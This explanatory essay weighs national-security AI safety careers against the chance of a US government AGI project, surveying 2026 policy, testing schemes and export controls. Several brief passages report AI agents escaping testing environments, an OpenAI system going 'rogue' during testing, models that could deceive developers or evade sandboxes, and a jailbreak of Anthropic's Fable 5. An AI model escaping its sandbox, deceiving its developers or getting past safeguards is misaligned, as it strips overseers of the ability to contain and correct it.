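# National security careers in AI safety if no government AGI project is ever built

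## What is the bet behind taking a cleared job?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Some people in the field work for or alongside US defense and intelligence agencies, usually in cleared jobs, which require a security clearance, or official permission to see classified information. One reason they do this is that they expect the federal government to eventually build the most capable AI itself or take control of the companies that do. For now, private firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, known as frontier developers, build the most capable AI. Anyone who takes a cleared job mainly to be in place when the government takes over is betting on a change that may never happen.

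### Cleared jobs and who offers them

An employer has to sponsor a clearance application, and investigators then look into the applicant's past. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study by the legal research institute LawAI of how the US government could bring in AI experts during a crisis, puts the wait for a Secret clearance at several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information (intelligence that agencies restrict to approved readers) can take from six months to over a year. Only US citizens qualify. Current illegal drug use, including marijuana use in states that have legalized it, generally rules an applicant out, according to *AI policy in the US government* by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

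Federal agencies are the obvious employers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and the security of classified networks, has a Super Intelligence Security Center, and the Pentagon's central AI office is now called the Super Intelligence Office. In October, the NSA center joined several civilian offices in advising organizations on how to prepare for AI incidents (NSA, 2026). An executive order and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 divided further AI security tasks among the agencies. One of these, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, is a classified benchmark of how capable AI models are at cyber operations, which almost by definition requires cleared staff.

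The national laboratories hire too. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, has a National Security AI Office. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written from the laboratory, argues that a defense program that predates capable machine intelligence cannot by itself keep the country secure against AI-enabled threats. Contractors and federally funded research centers, of which RAND is the best known, also work with the agencies, and people commonly move between them and government. Some of the jobs are advertised directly to safety-minded applicants. The effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* has advertised for an AI security architect in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, both for national security work. AI companies also need cleared staff to support models on classified networks.

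None of this amounts to a government AGI project, in which the state itself directs the building of the most capable AI, either in its own laboratory or by taking command of private ones. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do almost all cognitive work at least as well as people. Such a project is usually compared to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes a 2024 recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a program on that model. Testing agreements, contracts and security rules can constrain a company heavily and still fall well short of a government project. A gradual build-up of such controls is called staged state control, or soft nationalization.

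### The argument for getting in early

Different writers supply the parts of this argument. Put together, it runs like this:

1. The US government may take over frontier AI development.
2. It may do so suddenly, and largely in secret.
3. Clearances take months to get, and the trust of senior officials takes longer.
4. A safety expert who applies on the day of the takeover will therefore arrive after the main decisions.
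5. So people who want a say in those decisions should already hold cleared jobs.

*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the fullest statement of the first step. It argues that states will want to control AGI and limit its spread once they see it as a route to power, as nuclear weapons were. It adds that national security thinkers are likely to notice this before elected officials do. If that is true, it is a reason to prefer working at the Pentagon or the NSA over a congressional office. The essay is fairly hopeful about state control because fewer independent developers would mean fewer chances of a fatal mistake, but it acknowledges the dangers of concentrated power and a race with China.

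Another argument for the same premise is based on espionage. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to keep determined states from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This evidence supports the premise less than it seems to, because it gives the state a reason to guard the labs, which is a much smaller task than running them.

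The suddenness in step 2 borrows from a general point about politics. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* describes "policy windows", short periods in which a crisis makes large changes possible. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act a month and a half after the attacks of September 11, 2001. COVID-19 turned long-time biosecurity specialists into trusted advisers almost overnight, and people who switched into the subject only then may have come too late to matter much. (The same list includes the restrictions on cigarette advertising, which came years after the Surgeon General had linked smoking to lung cancer, so not every window opens with a bang.)

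*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* forecasts that AGI will by default stay a closely guarded secret for some months, known only to leadership, security staff and a few teams in an internal silo. That silo would presumably be at the developer, so an analyst at NSA headquarters would know no more than everyone else until the company chose to tell the government. If the first months of AGI matter most, the forecast is a reason to work inside the company rather than in government.

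Clearance times alone do not justify step 3. If hiring and clearance together take eighteen months, a person should start about eighteen months before the takeover, which is an argument for good timing but hardly for a ten-year career. Seniority takes longer. *Working in US AI policy* (80,000 Hours, 2019) uses a very simple model to estimate that the average federal employee in Washington spends about 6% of their career in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career officials. More recently, 80,000 Hours has advised against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step into AI policy, because reaching a senior position usually takes too long, though it adds that fairly junior people can make a big difference where decision makers defer to experts. Still, someone who joins early at a low level could easily be cleared and in place when the takeover comes but have no influence.

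Safety researchers might also get into a government project without taking a cleared job first. A government that took command of a frontier developer would need the engineers who built its models, and would have to clear them, however slow and painful that was. The company's safety researchers might then join the project too, at least those who are citizens and pass. LawAI also proposes a national AI reserve corps, a pool of experts who would hold clearances in advance, train together, keep their ordinary jobs and come in during a crisis. One reason it gives is that AI changes so fast that people working at the technological frontier, most of them outside government, usually have the most current expertise. That counts against early placement, because a specialist who leaves the frontier to wait for a takeover may have outdated knowledge by the time it happens. But the corps is only a proposal,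 and even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months.

### What fails if development stays private

Step 1 is the premise that fails in this scenario. Without a government takeover, there is no state laboratory to work in, so a cleared job loses its largest potential benefit, the chance to influence how the government builds AGI.

The remaining steps still apply on a smaller scale, because governments also make sudden and secret decisions about AI that other people build. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (interstice, 2026) reposts an Axios report on months of private talks that began in the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help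 break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. The public learned of this only in December.

So the state intervened in frontier research without owning any of it, and for several months only insiders could influence how it did so. Some of those insiders worked at the companies, but the episode is still decent evidence that being in government early can be worthwhile when private companies develop AI.

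Clearances may also come to matter inside the companies. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the NSA is considering rules that could require clearances for AI work on cryptography at private firms and give the agency a first look at the findings. A researcher might then need a clearance to keep doing a private-sector job. That would help people who already have one, but it is a very different benefit from a role in a government AGI project.

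### A case that needs no government project

*AI safety in national security*, a November 2026 career review from 80,000 Hours, makes a case of this more modest kind. The agencies already use AI where mistakes could do the most harm: in autonomous weapons, cyber operations, and the analysis of intelligence that leaders rely on when deciding whether to use force. Defense spending gives the government substantial influence over what AI companies build. Few people inside government know the full range of AI risks, so one more who does could make a large difference. The state can also defend against misuse of AI by others. The review's published summary does not mention a government AGI project, and none of these reasons depends on one.

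That is a shift of emphasis from the organization's older advice. In *Working in US AI policy*, revised in 2023, 80,000 Hours suspected that the national security community would get involved in developing advanced AI as well as using it. But it noted that development was mainly private and that the government's eventual role, direct or indirect, was uncertain. The new summary's argument doesn't rely on state-led development, which was one part of the older case.

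Of the reasons behind this bet, the shortage of expertise has the firmest support. LawAI interviewed people across government, industry, academia and nonprofits, and found that federal AI teams, including those at CAISI and the national laboratories, are typically small and overextended. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary from October, argues that the problem is getting worse. It is harder to establish what national security officials in general believe about AI. Verman and Karlen (2026), in *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey*, describe a survey of practitioners by two nonprofits as the first of its kind.

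The misuse argument is plausible on its face. LawAI's scenarios include a hostile actor who repurposes a frontier model to speed up cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and LawAI holds that a crisis with broad effects on national security will require federal leadership. The argument from spending needs the most care. The Defense Department asked for $17.8 billion for science and technology research, including AI, in fiscal year 2024, but the size of the budget doesn't show how much of it a new employee will ever steer.

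80,000 Hours rates the risk of doing accidental harm as higher in government AI work than on most other paths in AI governance. Most colleagues will not be putting AI safety first, and a bad policy is much harder to reverse than a bad think tank report. A safety specialist can also help create the false impression that someone is managing the risks. This worry is especially strong in defense, because an expert who approves a system has no settled standard to judge it by. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that governments have not yet agreed on how much risk from AI systems is tolerable.

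*AI policy in the US government*, an 80,000 Hours guide written before the 2026 midterm elections, noted a significant potential for harm at the Defense Department, where the organization had not recommended many roles. Its later full review of national security careers suggests that it now views the area more favorably. The older guide also warns bluntly that a career in US AI policy is "high-risk, high-reward" and may well achieve little.

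The blog Cold Takes, in a list of jobs that could help with AI risk, advises against rushing into a job that is a mediocre fit and prefers that people build skills elsewhere until they find a great fit. Seeking early placement pushes people toward whichever cleared job is available first. Someone who doubts that a takeover is near has little reason to accept that pressure.

### Compared with what?

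Taking a cleared job could be a mistake even if all of these reasons are sound, because the people who can get one usually have other good options. A machine learning engineer who could pass a clearance investigation might instead do safety research at a frontier developer, test models at CAISI, or advise a congressional committee. The choice should depend on counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if the person takes the cleared job and what would happen otherwise.

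That difference has two parts. The first is what the next candidate would have done in the job, a problem the philosopher William MacAskill took up in a 2014 paper on replaceability, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *career choice* cites. In a defense office, the next candidate may well be competent and conscientious but know little about how people could lose control of an AI system, so the specialist could add a great deal. The second is what the specialist would have done elsewhere, which is also valuable because few people have this knowledge.

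Which option is better also depends on who builds the most capable AI systems. A government AGI project would make it more valuable to already be inside the government. If companies keep building these systems, a cleared employee can influence them only from outside, through purchasing, testing and security rules, while the same person could work on them directly at a frontier developer.

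## How close is the United States to a government AGI project?

The United States has no publicly known government AGI project, and little suggests that one is about to start. Its controls over private AI companies did grow quickly in 2026. There have also been talks about a government shareholding, a large program for AI in science, and an order to call all AI "super intelligence". Most of these developments would not help someone who took a cleared job to be in place early, even though any of them can look at first glance like the start of a government takeover.

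### Four arrangements

Commentators use "nationalization" and "Manhattan Project" for arrangements that differ a great deal in who decides which models to train.

| Arrangement | Who decides what to train | Who employs the researchers | Does early placement pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | A government agency | The government or its contractor | Yes, more than anywhere else |
| Forced merger of private firms under state command | Government officials | The merged firm | In part |
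| Private firms under staged state control | The companies, within limits that officials set | The companies | A little |
| Government that only buys and uses AI | The companies | The companies | No |

A state laboratory and a forced merger both count as a government AGI project. The argument for entering national security work early best fits the laboratory. An agency would have to staff it from scratch, and would probably turn first to people its officials know who already hold clearances. Those people could help write the safety rules before the first large training run.

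A merger would bring in the companies' own safety researchers along with their models. A cleared official would still have a working relationship with the agency in charge, which most of those researchers lack. The value of that relationship depends on the agency. Years at the NSA might help very little if Congress put the Energy Department in charge.

In late 2026 the United States government has a fair amount of staged control over AI and is also a large customer. Under staged control, the companies still make the training decisions, and staff with security clearances influence only the limits. If the government only buys and uses AI, the bet on early placement fails completely, though the job may be worth doing for other reasons.

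### The proposals of 2024 and 2025

The best-known forecast of a takeover is the essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no startup could handle superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government would not necessarily have to seize the AI companies. In one version, they more or less volunteer for a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, which is closer to the merger in the table than to a state laboratory.

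In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for an AGI program modeled on the Manhattan Project. The specific measures it proposed were multiyear contracting authority and funding for AI, cloud and data center companies, plus the highest defense priority rating for the supplies they need. The call is weak evidence that officials want a state laboratory, because private firms could still choose what to train under all of these measures.

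*America's Superintelligence Project*, by the consultancy Gladstone AI, followed in April 2025. Gladstone took a national project as given and asked what it would need to survive theft, sabotage and loss of control over the AI. A government takeover would not by itself fix the companies' weak security, because the project would inherit their exposed data centers and their dependence on parts made in China.

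By September 2026 RAND was recommending a less committal strategy, "Freedom of Action", in a paper on superintelligence that Clark (2026) summarized in *Import AI 473*. RAND argues that because nobody knows how the next phase will go, the government should spend money now to keep its options open. Its recommendations include investing in safety research, learning what frontier systems and computing power exist at home and abroad, overhauling the security agencies, and preparing emergency plans. A government that followed this advice would want more AI specialists with clearances but would put off any decision about a project of its own.

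The nuclear comparison also has critics within the national security world. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in the magazine War on the Rocks, that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. One difference is that the Army in 1942 created an industry that hardly existed, while frontier AI already has customers, shareholders and competing suppliers. A government that wanted to command the industry would have to take control from existing companies.

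### Owning shares is different from giving orders

The 2026 proposal closest to government ownership was financial. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that President Trump would meet AI companies about a plan to give Americans equity in firms like OpenAI. The administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but no legal mechanism existed for this plan.

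A month later, NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), drawing on a Financial Times report, described a proposal for leading AI companies to each put 5% of their equity into a single government vehicle. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had championed the idea. Executives suggested modeling it on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI's 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation investors gave the company in March. The plan would probably need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether OpenAI's rivals supported it.

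A 5% government stake in OpenAI would not let officials decide what the company trains. The administration paid $8.9 billion for 10% of Intel and took no seat on its board. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public stake of 50%, which could give the government substantial power over a company if the shares carried full voting rights. Even then, vetoing a company's decisions as a shareholder would fall far short of having a government agency run the training.

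A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in The Cairo Review and the fullest recent treatment of the subject, interprets the phrase as an early sign of contingency planning, not an immediate plan. That seems right. The wording shows that congressional staff now think nationalization is worth mentioning, which is new, but a draft bill does not bind anyone.

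Some of the open calls for nationalization in 2026 came from critics of the companies. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the American left to aim at expropriating what he describes as a dangerous enterprise that is embedding itself in the security state. InternetUA's *Якщо "бульбашка" ШІ лусне* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, covers a Guardian article on a possible financial crash by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. They propose that the government consider nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if the market finds the two companies unviable, and then develop AI as a public good.

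That route could produce a project that meets the definition of a government AGI project, but the early-placement bet could still fail. A state that took over a bankrupt company to run it as a public service might well put a civilian body in charge, where years of Pentagon work with a security clearance would be of little use.

### New names and a voluntary accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" in federal usage (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The government's preferred term in official documents and communications is now "Super Intelligence", according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). AI researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, but the federal term covers all AI, including the software behind America.gov, a federal services website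 that Trump unveiled the same morning. So the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office is just the renamed Chief Digital and AI Office, and its new name isn't evidence that anyone there is building a superintelligence.

The same day, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding". The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) lists what companies are supposed to do:

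- monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers;
- keep an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- bring in an outside auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of the board oversee all of it.

Nobody in government directs any of these steps. The accord has no penalties or timeline, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). At the event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

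The accord followed what *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. The US government responded by letting the industry regulate itself. The text leaves room for later "laws or regulations", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only a start.

In early October Trump named a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the other members are the Pentagon's technology chief and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. The force will reach out to consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has no statutory authority and no budget,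 so it could not run a laboratory. But it puts an intelligence official at the center of AI policy, which slightly favors people who already work in intelligence. The force has 120 days to recommend what the federal government's role should be, according to Wasinger and Yang (2026) in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, so its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

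### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the program most easily mistaken for a government AGI project, partly because officials compare its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. Trump launched it in November 2025 to speed up scientific research by connecting AI, supercomputers and the national laboratories. In July 2026 the department received more than 5,000 applications and chose its first 278 projects, in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing.

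Universities lead 168 of the program's projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to 虎嗅网's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a column on the Chinese business site Huxiu. These teams use AI to design reactors or search for materials, rather than working under a common command to train the most capable general model. The funding is also too small for such an effort. Federal commitments exceed $5 billion, spread over the whole program, while Basu notes that OpenAI alone was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September.

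Genesis would still make a government AGI project quicker to set up if someone later decided to build one. It gives the national laboratories computing power, staff who know how to use it, and working ties to AI companies, all of which the project would need.

### Control that arrives in stages

The main alternative to the forecast of a government takeover is the view that soft nationalization will be enough. The Cairo Review describes a likely order of escalation.

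Government involvement begins with visibility, meaning that companies report on their models and computing clusters, let officials test them, and disclose incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order required some of this under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Today much of it happens through voluntary testing with CAISI. The next stage is conditional permission, where officials have a say over who may use a dangerous model or whether a company may release it. The third is operational integration, with classified development work, secure facilities, and government priority for chips and power. Nationalization becomes a serious option only if these stages fail to satisfy the government, or after a crisis.

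The expected result resembles the defense industry. AI companies would stay private but depend on the state, hold clearances, report to officials and give the government priority in an emergency. There would be plenty of jobs requiring security clearances, even without a government AGI project.

Events in 2026 mostly fit the thesis. The June 2026 directives created a voluntary process for officials to see models before release, and the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5. AI companies already support models on classified networks, which is a form of operational integration. The September accord fits less well. The Cairo Review predicted that disputes like the one over Fable 5 would build pressure for new authorities, but three months later the White House accepted one page of promises instead.

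The thesis itself is also too broad. If a testing agreement and a seizure are both points on one line, almost anything a government does will look like movement along it. It is more useful to ask whether a given control lets officials decide what a company trains. So far, the public record shows officials delaying releases and asking for pauses, but not ordering a company to build a particular model.

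### What could trigger a takeover

Four kinds of event could push Washington further, in the Cairo Review's account:

- a model crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, for example in cyber operations or biology;
- officials lose visibility, and learn too late about a major training run or jump in capability;
- the military comes to depend on frontier models and demands guaranteed access to them;
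- a geopolitical shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

Something like the first has arguably happened already. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of what it could do in cyber operations, and officials responded to the companies' encryption warnings by asking for a pause. That response is the best available evidence of how the government behaves when a private company reaches a frightening capability, and it suggests staged control. But it is only one case, and the companies came forward voluntarily and were willing to talk. The government might respond much more harshly to a company that hid the same discovery.

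Visibility also partly failed in 2026, when AI agents escaped their testing environments. Stan reported that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation nonprofit METR. The investigation suggests that the agency expects OpenAI and Anthropic to remain private companies.

The military's dependence on AI companies is growing, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the uses of Anthropic's models showed that a supplier's refusal can turn into a political fight. A geopolitical shock is the hardest of the four to predict and the most likely to make a president disregard the drawbacks, since a government that believes it is losing a race may accept disruption it would otherwise avoid.

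### Law, money and the case against state control

The courts would be the first obstacle for a president who wanted to seize an AI company. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Congress could grant that authority, but the Constitution would still require the government to compensate the owners. In September OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which is more than 150 times what the government paid for its stake in Intel. The Cairo Review also cites unsettled questions of liability, intellectual property and antitrust, and notes that the leading labs are tied into cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products. Google DeepMind would be particularly hard to take over because Google uses its models throughout the rest of its business.

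A takeover is still possible despite these obstacles, which mainly mean that it would take a larger crisis to bring one about. Courts and legislators can move quickly in a war, and the government could command a company's work through contracts and priority orders without buying the company.

Some also oppose state control on principle. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the policy analyst Adam Thierer observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth. The historical point is fair, but it isn't enough to show that state control of AI would be wrong, because such calls may occasionally be justified. Few people would prefer a private market in nuclear weapons, for example.

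The practical objections are stronger. A lab under state command could lose its best researchers and slow down, even with privileged access to computing power. The Cairo Review makes this point about China, but American researchers are at least as free to quit. Heavy intervention by Washington could also push customers toward open models, especially Chinese ones, that US officials can't switch off. And a single national project would remove the rivals who might expose its mistakes. Officials who find these objections convincing will prefer staged control for as long as it works.

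### How long is "never"?

Few published sources give a probability for a government AGI project. Aschenbrenner gave a date range in 2024 but no percentage, and the Cairo Review wrote in mid-2026 that the United States is "not close to formal nationalization today". On the evidence above, someone could reasonably put the chance of a project starting by the end of 2030 at 3%, or at 20%. To put it above 50%, they would have to be confident that a crisis will happen and that a government will respond to it very differently from how the current one responded to the events of 2026.

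Any such figure needs an end date, because a project that has not started could always start the following year, and someone choosing a job cannot wait to find out. December 31, 2030 is a sensible date. The period up to then covers all of Aschenbrenner's window, the 2028 presidential election and almost two years of the next administration. It also gives someone who applies now time to get a security clearance and work for about three years, which is long enough to find out whether the job has any value without a government takeover.

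"Never" then means that neither a state laboratory nor a forced merger begins by that date. Government shareholdings, testing rules and release restrictions do not count, however strict, unless officials start deciding what the companies train. A secret project could begin without the public knowing. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and stayed hidden from the public until August 1945. A modern equivalent would be harder to conceal, because it would need enormous data centers and would have to recruit well-known engineers from companies where colleagues would notice their absence.

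## What can cleared staff do about AI that private firms build?

Cleared staff can help the NSA decide which of private companies' models are dangerous, test models before release, help companies guard against theft, advise on export controls, and study what other countries are developing. As far as the public knows, only export controls have forced a company to withdraw a model. The Commerce Department used them to do this in June 2026, and a handful of senior officials seem to have made the decision.

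Two June 2026 directives set up most of the other channels: Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, and NSPM-11, a memorandum to the defense and intelligence agencies. Neither mentions export controls.

| Channel | Who runs it | What staff supply | What officials decide | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified benchmark | The NSA, with the Treasury and the civilian cyber agency CISA | Tests of hacking ability | Whether a model is a "covered frontier model" | The label puts no duty on the company |
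| Access before release | The same agencies; CAISI has its own agreements | Test results | What to tell the developer, and which partners to suggest for early access | The company can refuse, and can release anyway |
| Company security | The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence director | Threat intelligence, mock attacks, staff vetting | What help to offer | Only willing companies take part |
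| Export controls | The Commerce Department | Technical advice on a model's risks | Whether foreigners need a license to use it | Disputed legal basis; no say over training |
| Intelligence on foreign AI | The director of national intelligence | Collection and analysis | What to collect, and what to tell policymakers | No power over American firms |

### Which models count as dangerous

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the agencies 60 days to develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models cross it, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA),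 which defends civilian federal networks.

A technical employee has the most influence while the test is being built. Someone has to choose the tasks, give the model the tools and the number of attempts a serious attacker would have, and decide which results are alarming. If the testers give the model too little help, it will look safer than it is. People who have spent years evaluating models know this problem well, but a good hacker who is new to AI may not.

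The threshold covers only cyber ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that deceives its own developers, doesn't get the label unless it is also good at hacking. There is some overlap, because a model needs hacking skill to break out of a secured sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to the administration in October to ask for mandatory safety standards and independent testing. They also asked agencies to check more rigorously whether models can evade sandboxes. A safety specialist inside the NSA could argue for the same checks, but the order doesn't require the agency to run them.

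Officials share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected in August that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the companies involved or the reasoning behind any result. The complaint is fair, but the secrecy also makes a competent insider more valuable. A mistake in a classified benchmark may last until a cleared colleague notices it, because the graduate students who usually find mistakes in public benchmarks within weeks can't see it.

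The label makes a model eligible for the early-access scheme but doesn't oblige the company to do anything for the government. CISA also has instructions to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, which can include covered models.

### Access before release

Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can ask whether a model in development meets the definition, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and officials choose those partners together. Partners often get a model before the public does, so government testers could have more than 30 days before general release.

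The White House finished the framework by its deadline in early August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It then decided to show the details only to companies in the process, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day. The White House still had not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

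It is hard to tell how much testing has happened under the scheme. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in late August that the agency wanted access to every commercial model, but he did not say whether any developer had handed over an unreleased one. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) adds that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or using it to test the security of classified networks. These kinds of access give an analyst a chance to influence a release only if the model is not yet public.

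The scheme also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is a strange gap. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a licensing requirement. That is narrower than the ban on mandatory licensing of new models that Defense One describes, because it doesn't affect any powers officials have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

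Still, the scheme itself gives testers no power to stop a release. Some officials were already pushing in May for a system with first access but no veto, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A tester who finds a dangerous flaw can tell the developer, who may well fix it, or a superior, who may be able to take it to someone with more authority.

Congress could give the testers' findings more force. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had gone rogue during testing, House members proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt models. A bipartisan group of six proposed mandatory security audits by auditors that the Commerce Department would accredit (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). The NSA is also considering cryptography rules that could give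 it a stronger claim to see private research than the June order gives it to see models.

### Help against theft

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) required the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to form security partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days, or by the end of October at the latest. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, stage joint mock attacks on AI systems, help vet employees, strengthen data centers, and do security research that companies can't do alone. Companies can also get the kind of technical support that defense contractors receive.

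The threats listed in the memorandum include distillation, in which an adversary queries a model systematically and trains a copy on the answers. The NSA does its part of the work through its Super Intelligence Security Center, called the AI Security Center until the autumn. The NSA says the center promotes good security practice and looks for weaknesses in AI systems.

Helping AI companies prevent the theft of their models is probably the best use of a clearance while private firms lead AI development. Even an excellent security engineer at a company may not know which of its suppliers a foreign intelligence service has compromised. Someone at the NSA might know, and could help the company act on it. Companies have every reason to accept this help because the models are their own property, so it matters little that the scheme is voluntary.

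Theft is only one of the dangers. The White House memorandum defines "AI security" as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, but even a perfectly guarded model could have goals its developer never intended. The memorandum also directs agencies to prioritize research on controllability, the ability to monitor and correct a system, but for the government's own missions. Some of that research could be useful to companies too, if the agencies are allowed to share it.

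### What other countries are building

NSPM-11 makes the director of national intelligence responsible for prioritizing intelligence collection and analysis on foreign AI, from chips to models to government policy. The State Department is supposed to work out how to share the findings with allies.

Cleared staff can influence American companies indirectly. A president who believes China is three months behind in AI will be reluctant to ask American companies to slow down, but may feel differently if the gap is two years. An analyst who estimates the gap correctly, whether it is small or large, could therefore affect decisions about every frontier developer. But an estimate passes through many people before it reaches the president, and any of them can ignore it.

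Not all of this work is secret. Horizon Launchpad notes that CAISI has evaluated foreign models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. Clearances are more useful for learning about unreleased foreign models, or about what their developers' governments plan to do with them.

### Export controls and Fable 5

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. This type of letter is a notice to one company that it needs a license for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a license before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic employees, could access the Fable and Mythos models.

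Amazon had earlier raised concerns about safety at Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing (Axios, *Inside the White House's AI power center*, 2026). Anthropic understood that someone had given the government a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic did not name the source in its statement, so Amazon's concern and the jailbreak may have been separate matters.

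After receiving the letter on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the threat, and officials offered only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, it turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

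Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and officials may have had stronger evidence that they kept classified. The public evidence was thin. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which also discusses the unsettled legal question of whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a prompt and gets a reply. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the use of export control law was unprecedented because the order targeted the mere use of a model.

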